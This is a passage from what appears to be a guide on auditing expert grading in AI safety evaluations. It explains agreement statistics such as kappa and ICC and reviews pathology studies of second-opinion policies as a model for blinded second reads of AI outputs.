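The same steps for a set in which half the outputs are unsafe give the second column below.

| Average result for 1,000 outputs | 5% unsafe | 50% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
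| Both graders flag | 34.4 | 321.3 |
| Only one grader flags | 106.3 | 207.5 |
| Neither grader flags | 859.4 | 471.3 |
| Raw agreement | 89.4% | 79.3% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.58 |

The graders did better on the first set by raw agreement and better on the second by kappa. Their skill was the same on both, so neither measure depends on the graders alone. On either set, they agree on 68% of the unsafe outputs and 90.5% of the safe ones. Raw agreement is the average of those two percentages, weighted by the share of outputs that are unsafe and safe. When more of the outputs are unsafe, raw agreement falls, but chance agreement falls much further, so kappa rises. If only 1% of the outputs were unsafe, the same two graders would agree on 90.3% of all outputs, with a kappa of 0.10.

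A published agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of cases. Suppose two clinicians agree 74% of the time on whether a response is desirable, the middle of the range that OpenAI reported. Their kappa is 0.48 if each calls half the responses desirable, but only 0.19 if each calls 80% desirable.

Medical laboratories have had the same difficulty. McHugh's guide to kappa for medical researchers describes a comparison of human and automated checks for abnormal samples. The two methods agreed on 94.2% of the samples, but kappa was only 0.555. McHugh concluded that a laboratory director could not tell from these figures whether there was a serious problem.

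Some researchers report an adjusted version of kappa to remove the effect of prevalence. *Visual assessment of movement quality*, a study of people judging a single-leg squat, calculates it as twice the observed agreement minus one. For the two graders above, this gives 0.79 when 5% of outputs are unsafe and 0.59 when 50% are. With two categories, this version is only raw agreement on a different scale, so it still depends on the mix of outputs.

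It is also optimistic to assume that graders' errors are independent, because experts probably tend to miss the same subtle dangers. In the extreme case, both graders would miss the same 20% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flag the same 5% of safe ones, yet raw agreement would be 100% and kappa would be 1.

### The intraclass correlation for scores

When graders give scores on a scale, auditors often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the outputs:

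ICC = variance between outputs / (variance between outputs + variance from grading error)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) measures how well a single score separates better outputs from worse ones, so it falls when the outputs are all about equally good, even if the graders are just as careful. Suppose a grader's scores typically miss an output's true score by one point, so that the error variance is 1. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the ICC is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80. If their standard deviation is only half a point, the ICC is 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.20.

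This could easily happen in a safety evaluation. In the graded exercise that Mowshowitz discusses, no report scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. With scores in such a narrow range, a low ICC would be weak evidence of poor grading.

The standard error of measurement is more useful here because it gives the typical size of a grading error in points. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, calculates it as the standard deviation of the observed scores times the square root of (1 − ICC). In the example it is one point for both sets of outputs, and an auditor can compare that directly with how far a typical score is from the release cutoff.

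Versions of the ICC differ mainly in whether they count a consistent difference in strictness as error. Suppose one grader scores every output exactly two points higher than another, and the true scores again have a standard deviation of 2. The consistency version ignores the gap and gives 1.00, while the absolute-agreement version counts it and gives 0.67. Consistency may be enough for ranking outputs that the same people have graded. But if a score of 3 triggers a safeguard, the two-point gap matters a great deal because it can determine whether the safeguard is triggered.

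Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both versions, because a consistency figure higher than the agreement figure indicates a systematic difference between graders. Researchers often don't say which version they used. *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies*, a review of questionnaires for cancer patients, reports that an ICC can be calculated in ten ways and that none of the studies using one stated which.

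### Three or more graders

Cohen's kappa compares only two graders, and both must have graded every item. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of graders and with missing grades:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average difference between grades that different people gave the same output. Expected disagreement is the average difference between two grades picked at random from the whole set. Alpha therefore measures how much closer grades of the same output are than grades picked at random. The auditor can count every mismatch equally or give distant grades more weight, as with kappa.

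Alpha suits designs like the breast study, where each pathologist read only some of the slides, but it has the same prevalence problem as kappa. For the two graders with 5% unsafe outputs, both statistics are 0.33.

Developers may also average several experts' scores, as the researchers did in the *Threshold Exceedance Framework*. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how reliable the average of k graders will be, where r is the ICC of one grader:

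reliability of the average = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single grader's scores have an ICC of 0.50, the average of two graders' scores has a reliability of 0.67, of three 0.75, of five 0.83 and of nine 0.90. Adding a third grader raises reliability by about 0.08, but adding four more to a panel of five raises it by only 0.07.

A developer could report 0.83 for a panel of five even though each member's reliability was 0.50. An auditor needs to know which figure the developer is using, especially if five experts took part in a pilot study but only one will grade each output in the real evaluation. The formula also assumes that the graders' errors are independent. If every expert is too easily impressed by a fluent laboratory plan, averaging their scores won't correct that bias. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that measures of agreement cannot detect a bias that the graders share.

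### Where the usual cut-offs come from

Researchers often call a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". These labels come from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). Landis and Koch introduced them to discuss one example, in which two neurologists judged how likely patients were to have multiple sclerosis. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" but thought them useful as benchmarks for that example.

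Later writers repeated the labels much more often than the caution. McHugh attributes the labels to Cohen and objects that they are too lenient, because a kappa of 0.61 would count as substantial. McHugh recommends having little confidence in results below 0.60, mistakenly reasoning that a reliability of 0.50 to 0.60 means 40 to 50% of the data are wrong. In the running example with 5% unsafe outputs, kappa is 0.33 even though each grader marks 94% of the outputs correctly.

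*An Active Learning Approach for Rapid Characterization of Endothelial Cells*, a study of tumour images, acknowledges that the meaning of kappa depends on prevalence and on differences between the raters. That dependence should rule out a universal cut-off, yet in the same sentence the paper reports that researchers generally regard 0.6 or more as substantial agreement.

The label for the same readings can change with the calculation. Agreement on the breast readings is "substantial" without weights, at 0.66, and "almost perfect" with quadratic weights, at 0.83. Counting benign tissue and atypia as one category raises the unweighted figure to 0.79, just short of "almost perfect".

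Cut-offs for the ICC also vary. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* uses a scale on which 0.75 to 0.90 is good and higher values are excellent, while *Intra- and Interday Reliability of Spine Rasterstereography* uses one on which any value from 0.75 up is excellent. An ICC of 0.80 would therefore be good on the first scale and excellent on the second.

Developers would do better to base a standard on which errors they can accept when deciding whether to release a model. If that decision depends on finding nearly all dangerous outputs, the standard should specify the largest share that graders may miss, because no value of kappa guarantees that they will stay within that limit.

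### What to report

The full cross-table is the most useful thing to publish, because readers can calculate almost any coefficient from it and see the pattern of disagreement. In the example that Landis and Koch analysed, a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans agreed on only 64 of the 149 Winnipeg patients, which gives a kappa of 0.21. In 70 of the 85 disagreements, the Winnipeg neurologist was more confident that the patient had multiple sclerosis. The two were largely applying different thresholds, which a low kappa alone would not have shown.

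The auditor should also report agreement separately for unsafe and safe outputs. With reference grades, this means reporting how often the graders agreed on each kind of output, along with each grader's sensitivity and specificity. The two graders in the running example agree on 68% of unsafe outputs and 90.5% of safe ones, whatever the share of unsafe outputs. In real work, these percentages can still change if the unsafe outputs become more subtle.

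Without reference grades, the auditor can use specific agreement, which counts each grader's flags and asks how many the other grader shared:

agreement on flags = (2 × both flag) / (2 × both flag + only one flags)

With 5% unsafe outputs, agreement on fails is 68.8 / (68.8 + 106.3), or 39%, and agreement on passes is 94%. When one of these graders flags an output as unsafe, the other usually doesn't, even though they agree on 89.4% of outputs overall. Both figures change with prevalence, to 76% and 82% when half the outputs are unsafe, so they describe the graders' work on one particular set. *Inappropriate Prescriptions in Older People*, which adapts a screening tool for unsuitable medicines, reports agreement in this way alongside kappa, with confidence intervals for both.

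Confidence intervals matter because kappa is often very imprecise. An approximate standard error for two graders is:

standard error = √(observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / number of items) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. For 1,000 outputs of which 5% are unsafe, the interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.45. With 100 outputs, it would run from roughly −0.04 to 0.71, so it would be hard to tell chance agreement from good agreement. Small medical studies have the same problem. In *Inter-institutional pathology consultations for breast cancer*, two medical oncologists rated how much differences between pathology reports might affect treatment. Their weighted kappa over 80 cases was 0.36, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.60.

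When many people each grade many items, treating every grade as independent makes the interval too narrow. A strict grader is strict on item after item, so 60 grades from one person carry less information about graders in general than 60 grades from 60 people. Elmore and colleagues allowed for this by including the variation between pathologists:

variance of the overall rate = [variance between readers' rates + rate × (1 − rate) / items per reader] / number of readers

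The study's confidence interval for overall concordance was 73.4% to 77.0%. Treating all 6,900 readings as independent would have given an interval of about 74.3% to 76.3%, little more than half as wide.

### More outputs or more graders

A developer who can pay for 1,000 grades of each model must choose between grading many outputs once and grading fewer outputs several times. Stanford AIMS Lab explains a method called generalizability theory, which divides the variation in scores by its source. Suppose each model attempts the same n tasks and k graders score every answer. The reliability of a comparison between models is then:

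reliability = M / (M + T/n + G/k + E/(n × k))

M is the variance from real differences between the models. T is the variance from models being unusually good or bad at particular tasks, G is the variance from graders being unusually lenient or harsh toward particular models, and E is the variance from everything else. Suppose M is 1, T is 10, G is 0.2 and E is 20.

| How to spend 1,000 grades per model | Reliability |
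|---|---|
| One grader scores 1,000 tasks | 0.81 |
| Ten graders all score the same 100 tasks | 0.88 |
| Ten graders each score a different 100 tasks | 0.95 |

One grader's preferences affect the whole first evaluation, however many tasks it includes. The second evaluation reduces the effect of any one grader's preferences but covers few tasks. The third does best because it has many tasks and many graders, but no two people grade the same answer, so nobody can calculate their agreement. A sensible compromise is to have everyone grade a shared subset of answers and to divide the rest among as many graders as possible, with one grader per answer.

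*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings from documents rated once were consistently more stable than rankings from half as many documents rated twice, which supports spreading grades across more documents. The researchers had only three ratings per item, so they could not test large groups of raters.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, reached a different conclusion for some purposes. They studied how many items and how many ratings per item it takes to tell two AI models apart reliably. Their datasets, in which several people had labelled each item, included 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety and 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity (Korn and Welty, 2026, *Building better AI benchmarks*).

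The researchers built a simulator from these data. It generated human ratings along with labels from two models, one that matched the human pattern and one that was slightly worse. They varied the total number of ratings and the number per item, up to 500, and checked whether a statistical test could detect the difference between the models at the usual 5% level.

For every dataset, a total of 1,000 ratings or fewer was enough on at least one measure of performance, almost always with more than ten ratings per item. Adding items generally helped more when the researchers scored models against the majority label, while adding raters per item helped more when they used the full spread of human answers. Three ratings are too few to distinguish a 60–40 split from a 90–10 split. A companion study, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026), found that even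 five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common measures.

These simulations treated each item's ratings as unrelated to those of every other item, but in practice the same person rates many items and brings the same habits to all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, repeated the simulations while keeping track of who gave each rating. They drew new samples from the real data in three ways. The first chose raters separately for each item, which breaks the link between one person's ratings of different items. The second chose a group of raters and kept all of their ratings together. The third, used for the social media comments, sampled whole batches, because the same people had rated those comments in batches of 20.

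The table gives the smallest number of ratings needed to identify the worse model when the researchers had randomly changed 20% of its labels. They tested only a fixed list of totals up to 50,000, so the figures are approximate.

| Data and measure | Raters chosen separately for each item | Raters' habits preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety, majority label | 25,000 | Not reached at 50,000 |
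| Chatbot safety, spread of labels | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Comment toxicity, majority label | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Comment toxicity, spread of labels | 1,000 | 2,500 |

Preserving raters' habits raised the required number of ratings by two and a half to five times in the three cases where the researchers could measure it. The earlier figure of 1,000 ratings is therefore probably too low for evaluations in which a small group grades everything. The follow-up is limited because few public datasets identify their raters, and the researchers sometimes had to reuse the same people's ratings to simulate a larger group.

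The results apply most directly to checking an autograder against human grades, because the simulated models labelled items just as the people did. They apply less well to specialists judging whether a weapons plan would work, because experts who disagree about a chemical reaction cannot all be right, whereas the range of opinion about an offensive remark may be worth measuring in full. Many expert panels have fewer than ten members, so they cannot collect 40 or 100 grades per output. Such a panel can use Spearman–Brown to decide how many grades to average, and should store an anonymous grader identifier with every grade so that others can separate the graders' habits from the differences between outputs.

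Measuring agreement itself requires a different sample size calculation. Suppose an auditor expects two graders to agree on about 68% of unsafe outputs and wants a margin of error of plus or minus 10 percentage points. The auditor then needs 1.96² × 0.68 × 0.32 / 0.10², or about 84 unsafe outputs. If 5% of outputs are unsafe, a random sample would need about 1,680 outputs to include that many. Oversampling flagged outputs would reach 84 with a much smaller sample. Adding a third or fourth grader to a set with only 20 unsafe outputs would not make up for the missing outputs, because the result would still depend on those 20.

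## Organising the second read

In a second read, another expert interprets the same slide or AI output. This can catch a mistake before anyone acts on it, whereas a test set measures how often experts disagree without correcting any grades already in use. The organiser has to decide when the second read happens, whether the second reader knows the first result, who that reader is, and which cases to read again.

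### Guidelines and current practice

American pathologists have long shown unfamiliar cases to colleagues, but Raouf Nakhleh of the Mayo Clinic told Paxton (2015) that they did so haphazardly. Nakhleh co-chaired the panel that wrote the first evidence-based guideline on the practice, which the College of American Pathologists and an association of pathology directors published in 2015. The panel recommended that departments develop procedures for reviewing cases and complete the reviews in good time. It rated the evidence for both recommendations as low-quality because few studies had tracked patients' outcomes. Its other three statements, on documenting procedures, monitoring results and responding to poor agreement, were based on expert opinion.

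The College updated the guideline in April 2026 in *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction*. The first two statements are now strong recommendations, supported by evidence of moderate certainty. The other three became good practice statements, and the panel added a fourth, which favours grading scales with fewer levels where agreement is poor. In the methods supplement, Dintzis, Raab and colleagues (2026) list 52 studies supporting the first recommendation and 35 for the second. Most of these studies used existing records. The panel did no formal cost analysis.

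The College found error rates from 0.1% to 10%, depending on the method of review and the type of case. Because the range is so wide, a department with a low rate can't tell from that rate alone whether its pathologists are good or its reviewers are lax. The 2015 panel warned that a group finding fewer than one discrepancy or error in 1,000 cases may have a review process that isn't sensitive enough.

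The College says the second reader should ideally be independent, have at least as much expertise as the first, and work in a "psychologically safe environment". This means a junior pathologist can disagree with a senior one without fear of the consequences. Dintzis and colleagues warn that badly handled reviews can cause tension between coworkers, and recommend focusing on learning instead of blame.

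Most cases get only one read before sign-out. In *Surgical Pathology Case Reviews Before Sign-Out*, a College study of 45 laboratories, a second pathologist had reviewed 1,183 of 18,032 cases (6.6%). The median laboratory reviewed 8.2%. Pathologists asked for 46% of the reviews because the diagnosis was difficult, while departmental policy required another 43%. Laboratories with a policy reviewed 9.6% of their cases, compared with 6.5% at laboratories without one.

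British guidance left more to local judgement. The Royal College of Pathologists' *Quality assurance in histopathology and cytopathology reporting practice* (Helliwell and Allen, 2009) noted that neither the College nor the national health guidance body required double reporting for most diagnoses. It recommended double reporting, if resources allowed, for abnormal moles, melanoma and certain precancerous changes in the gullet and bowel. For everything else, it advised departments to write local protocols based on their own audits. The College has since archived the document. According to *Pathologists can get it right the first time*, by Varma, McCluggage and colleagues, routine review has become more common, in addition to the established practice of seeking a second opinion on difficult cases.

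### Before or after sign-out

If the second read happens before sign-out, the treating doctor receives only the corrected diagnosis. If the diagnosis changes after sign-out, the department has to issue an amended report and make sure it reaches whoever is now treating the patient, who may not be the doctor named on the original request. American patients often see their results before their doctor does, so a diagnosis that later changes can cause needless distress.

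The College therefore prefers review before sign-out, but counts a review as timely if the pathologist finishes it and makes any correction before treatment begins. A review for a tumour board can meet this standard even after the report is issued, because treatment usually doesn't begin until after the meeting.

The 2015 panel found only five studies that compared the two timings. In all five, serious disagreements or amended reports were less common with review before sign-out, but the differences were small. One institution amended 0.6% of reports with early review and 1.3% without it. In a study of several institutions, the rates were 0.12% and 0.16%. Counting amended reports also makes early review look better, because a correction made before release doesn't count as an amendment. Three of the studies compared a department's results with its own earlier ones, so other changes over the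 same period could explain part of the improvement.

*Prospective peer review in surgical pathology* (1995) describes six months in which a second pathologist at one institution checked all 2,694 diagnostic biopsies before the results were released. The checks found 32 major errors (1.2%) and took about four hours a day. That is about 12 minutes per biopsy and 16 hours per major error, assuming 130 working days. The average wait for a biopsy result rose by only about an hour and a half, from 1.44 to 1.50 days.

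Early review is most likely to fail when the department is short of time, because a reader with a deadline may only glance at the slide and agree. Late review allows more time, but any error it finds may already have affected the patient. It still helps measure how often a department makes mistakes.

### Blinded or open

A second read is blinded if the second reader doesn't know the first diagnosis, and open if they do. Open reading is the norm for American skin pathologists. In *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions* (Kerr, Longton and colleagues, 2022), most participants reported that as consultants they look at the slides first, then read the earlier opinion before finalising theirs.

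*Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022) is a randomised trial of how much the earlier opinion matters. Joann Elmore, who also ran the breast and skin studies, led the trial. Each of 149 skin pathologists read a set of 18 biopsies without any earlier diagnosis, then read the same set again at least a year later. In the second reading, they saw another specialist's real diagnosis for a random subset of the cases. The researchers had chosen these diagnoses to be either more or less severe than the participant's own first reading. For the remaining cases, they told participants that no earlier diagnosis was available.

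Compared with when they read these control cases, participants were 1.52 times as likely to move to a more severe class after seeing a more severe diagnosis, and 1.38 times as likely to move to a less severe class after seeing a less severe one. The pattern was similar among pathologists who had said beforehand that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all, so a second reader's claim to have ignored the first result is weak evidence that they did.

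The earlier diagnosis also led participants away from correct answers. MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known* reports that participants whose first reading had been right were 1.96 times as likely to move to a more severe class if they saw a more severe diagnosis. In a statement from UCLA Health, Elmore recommended blinding second readers whenever the aim is an independent opinion.

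Kerr and colleagues tested whether blinding also makes the final diagnosis more accurate. They compared single readings with two kinds of three-person review on 100 skin biopsies, 20 from each of the five treatment classes. In the blinded version, three specialists read each case independently. In the open version, the second reader saw the first diagnosis and the third reader saw both. The final class was the one that at least two readers chose, or the middle one if all three differed.

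| Method | Final class matched the expert panel | All three chose the same class | All three chose the same class when the final class was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 65.3% | – | – |
| Three blinded readers | 69.2% | 49.9% | 19.0% |
| Three open readers | 69.9% | 59.8% | 29.9% |

Both kinds of review improved accuracy by almost the same amount, four to five percentage points. This is compatible with the trial's apparently different result, because the trial always showed participants a diagnosis that differed from their own, so anyone who had been right the first time saw a wrong answer. In ordinary open review the first diagnosis is often correct, so following it helps about as often as it hurts.

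However, agreement between open readers is less informative. The table implies that three open readers who all agreed were wrong about 15% of the time, compared with 12% for blinded readers. The third open reader was also more confident after agreeing with the first two, whether or not they were right. In one case that the panel had called a thicker invasive melanoma, two of the 16 open groups unanimously chose class III, which covers melanoma that has not yet invaded.

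Blinding also has drawbacks. The second reader can't benefit from what the first reader noticed, and someone has to keep the first report out of sight. Kerr and colleagues suggest starting with a blinded read, then having the two pathologists discuss the case if they disagree. This keeps a record of what each thought independently and still lets them learn from each other.

### Colleague, subspecialist or outside institution

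A colleague in the same department is usually the quickest and cheapest second reader, but outside reviews find far more disagreement. In the studies the 2015 panel collected, the median rate of major discrepancies was 1.2% for reviews within an institution and 7.4% for reviews of another institution's cases.

Part of this gap probably comes from which cases are reviewed at another hospital. Hospitals tend to review outside slides when a patient arrives for cancer treatment or when the first doctor is unsure, and both kinds of case are harder than average. But colleagues who trained together or discuss cases every week may also make the same mistakes, which an outsider would be more likely to notice. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to send the same randomly chosen cases to both a colleague and an outsider.

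Outside review takes longer and costs money. Helliwell and Allen noted that referral work in Britain was largely unfunded. Small practices may have little choice but to use it, because a pathologist who works alone has no colleague to ask. The 2015 panel advised such practices to document every outside review and every case they discuss at a conference.

A subspecialist, who concentrates on one organ or disease, can be a colleague or an outsider. British health guidance required a specialist's review for a few uncommon cancers, such as thyroid cancer. For common problems, the specialist may have less to correct. In *Interpretation of skin biopsies by general pathologists*, two skin specialists quickly rechecked 589 routine biopsies without knowing the first diagnosis and agreed with it in 93.5% of cases. Specialists also struggle with the hardest cases. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies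 for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* found the fewest misclassifications when every reader was a specialist, but no strategy greatly reduced errors on early melanomas.

### Every case, fixed categories, a random sample or on request

Reading every case twice leaves no case unchecked, but most of the effort goes into confirming easy diagnoses. Many departments therefore choose fixed categories of cases for a second read. Nakhleh's department has two pathologists read every patient's first breast biopsy, whether or not the first reader finds cancer.

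*Improved quality of patient care through routine second review of histopathology specimens* (Kuijpers, Burger and colleagues, 2016) examined a year of second reads at a Dutch laboratory. The reads covered cases going to tumour boards, about 8% of the laboratory's cases. Of 6,796 specimens, 60 had a major discordance and 170 a minor one. In nine out of ten discordances, both diagnoses fell in the same broad category, such as two different malignant diagnoses. The most frequent problem was grading prostate cancer.

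Many departments recheck only the cases diagnosed as cancer, so they never find the lesions that the first reader missed. Nakhleh told Paxton that such misses make up as much as 70% of interpretive errors. Yet malignant tumours made up 45% of the reviewed cases in the 45-laboratory study, far more than any other kind of disease. Helliwell and Allen also doubted the value of double reporting every new cancer, and suggested that some negative biopsies might deserve the second read more.

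Reviews on request take little effort and cover the cases where the reader wants help, but they depend on readers knowing when they might be wrong. In Elmore's breast study, nearly half of the discordant readings came from pathologists who had not wanted a second opinion.

Stephen Raab and colleagues compared random and targeted review at one institution. According to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Focused review is more effective than random review in discovering errors*, pathologists spent five years rechecking a random 3.5% of all surgical cases. They then spent a year rechecking consecutive cases in five areas known to be difficult. Targeted review found errors in 13.2% of cases, compared with 2.6% for random review.

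The table compares how many second reads were done for each major error or discordance found in these studies. Only the last two rows come from the same institution, and the researchers defined "major" differently.

| Cases chosen | Second reads | Major findings | Reads per major finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every diagnostic biopsy (1995) | 2,694 | 32 | 84 |
| Cases for tumour boards (Kuijpers and colleagues) | 6,796 | 60 | 113 |
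| Random sample (Raab and colleagues) | 7,444 | 27 | 276 |
| Five difficult areas (Raab and colleagues) | 380 | 12 | 32 |

Targeted review is the better way to find errors, although its results varied. It found no major errors in two of the five areas, and a rate of 6% in the worst. Reviewers who knew they were checking a problem area may have looked harder.

Random review is better for estimating how many errors exist. If 3.5% of the cases contained 27 major errors, the institution probably made about 770 in five years, assuming the reviewers caught every error in the cases they reviewed. The review corrected very few of them, but it gave the department its only estimate of the total. Targeted review can't provide one, because nobody knows how the unreviewed cases compare with the chosen ones.

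A department can use its own records to choose which cases to read a second time. The 2015 panel cites work by Renshaw and Gould, who looked at which kinds of case had led to amended reports at one institution. Reviewing all the nondiagnostic and "atypical" or "suspicious" results would have covered 4% of cases and 14% of the amended reports. Reviewing all breast, gynaecological and endocrine cases, along with cell samples from elsewhere in the body, would have covered 26.9% of cases and 88% of the amended reports. Both plans would find more than three times as many amendments per case as random selection, so the second finds more mainly because it covers more cases. Amendments reveal only errors that someone has already noticed, so a category that nobody rechecks will look safe even if it isn't.

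### A second read for AI outputs

The best starting point for auditing graded outputs is the sequence that Kerr and colleagues suggest, a blinded read followed by a discussion of any disagreement. The auditor should recheck a random sample, to estimate how often grades are wrong, as well as outputs from categories that seem likely to contain mistakes. Both groups need to include outputs that the first grader passed, for the same reason that pathologists need to recheck negative biopsies.

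**What the second grader sees.** The second grader needs everything the first grader had, including the full conversation, the rubric and the same research tools. The auditor should hide the first grade, the first grader's comments and highlighted passages, and any autograder score. A highlighted sentence can give away the grade, and a grader who has seen an earlier opinion, including an autograder's, is no longer working blind. If the auditor sends only flagged outputs, graders will soon work out that every output they receive has a flag, so the batch should mix flagged and passed outputs without marking which is which.

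Some graders talk to the model themselves, as Anthropic's chemistry and biology experts did. A second expert can grade the transcript, but can't tell from it how the model would have answered better questions. To find out, the expert would have to run a new session, which the auditor should report as another test of the model, separate from the second read.

The first and second graders each submit a grade, a short reason and a confidence level before either can see the other's answer. The software then prevents anyone from changing these entries. If a grader later spots a slip, they add the correction as a new entry next to the old one. After the two graders talk, they record a final grade as a third entry. Helliwell and Allen similarly recommended that when a diagnosis changes after a tumour board, pathologists record the change in a supplementary report.

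The auditor calculates agreement from the two locked grades, while the people deciding on release use the final grade. If the auditor also used final grades, the graders would look almost perfectly consistent, because they would already have settled most of their differences.

A developer that runs its own grading software could still edit the records. One safeguard is to send the auditor a cryptographic hash of each day's grades, a short code calculated from the file. If anyone later changes a single grade, the file will no longer produce the same code. Before grading starts, the developer should also send the auditor a list of all the outputs it plans to have graded, so that it can't quietly drop the ones with awkward results.

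**Who appoints and pays the second grader.** In most hospitals, the second reader has no particular stake in whether a slide shows cancer. But an AI developer benefits if its model looks safe, and a grader who hopes for more work may be reluctant to give it bad news. The auditor should therefore choose the second graders and control the budget for paying them, even if the developer provides the money. The developer can object to a grader on security grounds, but should have to give its reasons in writing.

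Pay should not depend on the grades or on whether the two graders agree. A bonus for agreement would reward the second grader for guessing the first grader's grade. An hourly rate is safer than a fee per output, which rewards speed. These rules rest on general reasoning about conflicts of interest, because the pathology studies varied what readers knew but not who paid them.

A grader who works for an outside employer isn't necessarily independent in every respect. Two experts who wrote the rubric together may share a blind spot, even if they have different employers. In a small field such as chemical weapons, the auditor may not find an expert with no ties to the first grader. It can then choose the expert with the fewest ties and disclose those ties. Expertise matters as much as independence. A general biologist may be independent but still miss a flaw in a virology plan that the first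 grader caught.

The College's test of timeliness also works well for AI safety evaluations. A second read is timely if the graders finish it, and the developer makes any necessary changes, before people can use the model. If the review finishes after release, users may already have acted on a dangerous answer. A developer can add safeguards to a hosted model later, but it can't recall every copy of a model once it has published the weights (the numbers that make the model run). Managers who have announced a release also have a reason to explain away a bad grade.

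The time a second read takes is easy to estimate. Suppose 300 outputs need a second read, and each takes 20 minutes. That is 100 hours of work, or five days for four graders who each spend five hours a day on it. If graders disagree about 60 outputs and discuss each for ten minutes, two pairs working in parallel need another day. The developer then needs time to fix any problems and test the model again, because a grade given to the old version may not apply to the new one.

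If the schedule slips, the auditor should reduce the number of outputs and keep the time for each one the same, since rushed graders are more likely to approve outputs without enough scrutiny. The auditor should drop outputs at random within each category so that the sample stays representative. If two graders still disagree when the release meeting starts, the people making the decision should see both grades and the reasons for each.

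## Which cases to read twice, and what it gains

A department that can't read every case twice could make a better choice of second-reading policy if it knew how many errors each one removes. No hospital can try a dozen policies on the same patients, but Joann Elmore's team could work out how many errors each policy would have removed in its breast and skin test sets, because 27 to 39 pathologists had independently read each slide.

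### Turning single readings into second opinions

Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions*, took every possible trio of pathologists who had read the same breast slide, in every order. The first member of the trio gave the initial diagnosis. If the policy called for a second opinion, the second member gave one, and if the two agreed, their diagnosis was final. If they disagreed, the third member's reading was added, and the final diagnosis was the majority category or, if all three differed, the middle one. Kerr and colleagues also used this rule.

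A slide with 29 readers yields 29 × 28 × 27 = 21,924 ordered trios, and the whole test set yields 5,145,480. These trios all come from the same 6,900 readings, so their large number doesn't make the results more certain. The researchers calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the 115 pathologists.

The simulated second readers didn't see the first reader's diagnosis or discuss the case with them. About half of the pathologists said they normally hide their own diagnosis from a second reader, so the simulation matches only some real practice. This mismatch probably doesn't distort the totals much, since Kerr and colleagues found blinded and open review almost equally accurate on skin slides.

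### Breast biopsies

Pathologists reading alone misclassified 24.7% of the breast cases, judged against the expert panel's diagnoses. Second opinions on every case reduced this to 18.1%. Over-interpretation fell from 9.9% to 6.0%, and under-interpretation from 14.8% to 12.1%.

| Policy | Misclassified |
|---|---|
| One pathologist, no second opinion | 24.7% |
| Second opinion only if the first diagnosis is invasive cancer | 23.9% |
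| Second opinion if the first pathologist wants one or policy requires it | 19.2% |
| Second opinion on every case | 18.1% |
| One high-volume pathologist, no second opinion | 21.5% |
| Second opinion on every case, all readers high-volume | 14.3% |

The high-volume pathologists, 40 of the 115, read at least ten breast biopsies a week.

The least useful policy in the table, requiring a second opinion for a new diagnosis of invasive cancer, is very common. About two-thirds of American pathology laboratories have a policy on second opinions, and most of those policies include this requirement. Single pathologists misread only 3.9% of invasive cancers, so second readers had little to correct, and the small improvement could have been due to chance. Elmore and colleagues add that the check may still be worthwhile because the treatment can be so drastic.

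Letting pathologists choose which cases got a second opinion worked much better. They most often wanted one when they had diagnosed atypia, and in 71% of the readings where they wanted one, their laboratory's policy would not have required it. Second opinions also reduced errors on cases the first pathologist had found easy, though by less.

Single pathologists misclassified 52.2% of the atypia readings, and more than 34% were still wrong under every policy. When all cases got a second opinion, 55.9% of the atypia readings needed a third because the first two pathologists disagreed, compared with 3.7% for invasive cancer. All three pathologists gave different answers in 12.0% of the atypia trios.

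### Skin biopsies

*Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (2019) applied the same method to the skin study. The gain was much smaller.

| Cases that get a second opinion | Over-interpreted | Under-interpreted | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 41.6% | 47.9% |
| All | 3.1% | 41.7% | 44.8% |
| Those the first pathologist wants reviewed | 4.3% | 41.2% | 45.5% |
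| First diagnosis of thicker invasive melanoma | 4.7% | 43.3% | 48.0% |
| First diagnosis of any invasive melanoma | 3.8% | 44.7% | 48.5% |
| First diagnosis of any melanoma, including in situ | 3.7% | 44.8% | 48.5% |

Getting second opinions on every case halved over-interpretation but did not change under-interpretation. The three policies that required second opinions only for severe diagnoses increased under-interpretation and did not reduce total errors compared with a single reading.

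Suppose only class V diagnoses (thicker invasive melanoma, the most severe class) go for review. When the first reader correctly recognises a class V melanoma, two colleagues review it and can outvote the correct diagnosis. The review can't correct a first reader who mistakes one for something milder, because that case is never sent. Under this policy, the share of class V melanomas that ended up with too mild a diagnosis rose from 27.9% to 33.6%.

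In practice, colleagues would probably discuss a suspected melanoma before overruling it, so the damage may be smaller. But laboratory policies do require second opinions more often for severe diagnoses. Pathologists reported that their laboratory would require one for 10.5% of their class I diagnoses and 47.8% of their class V diagnoses.

### Independent errors and shared errors

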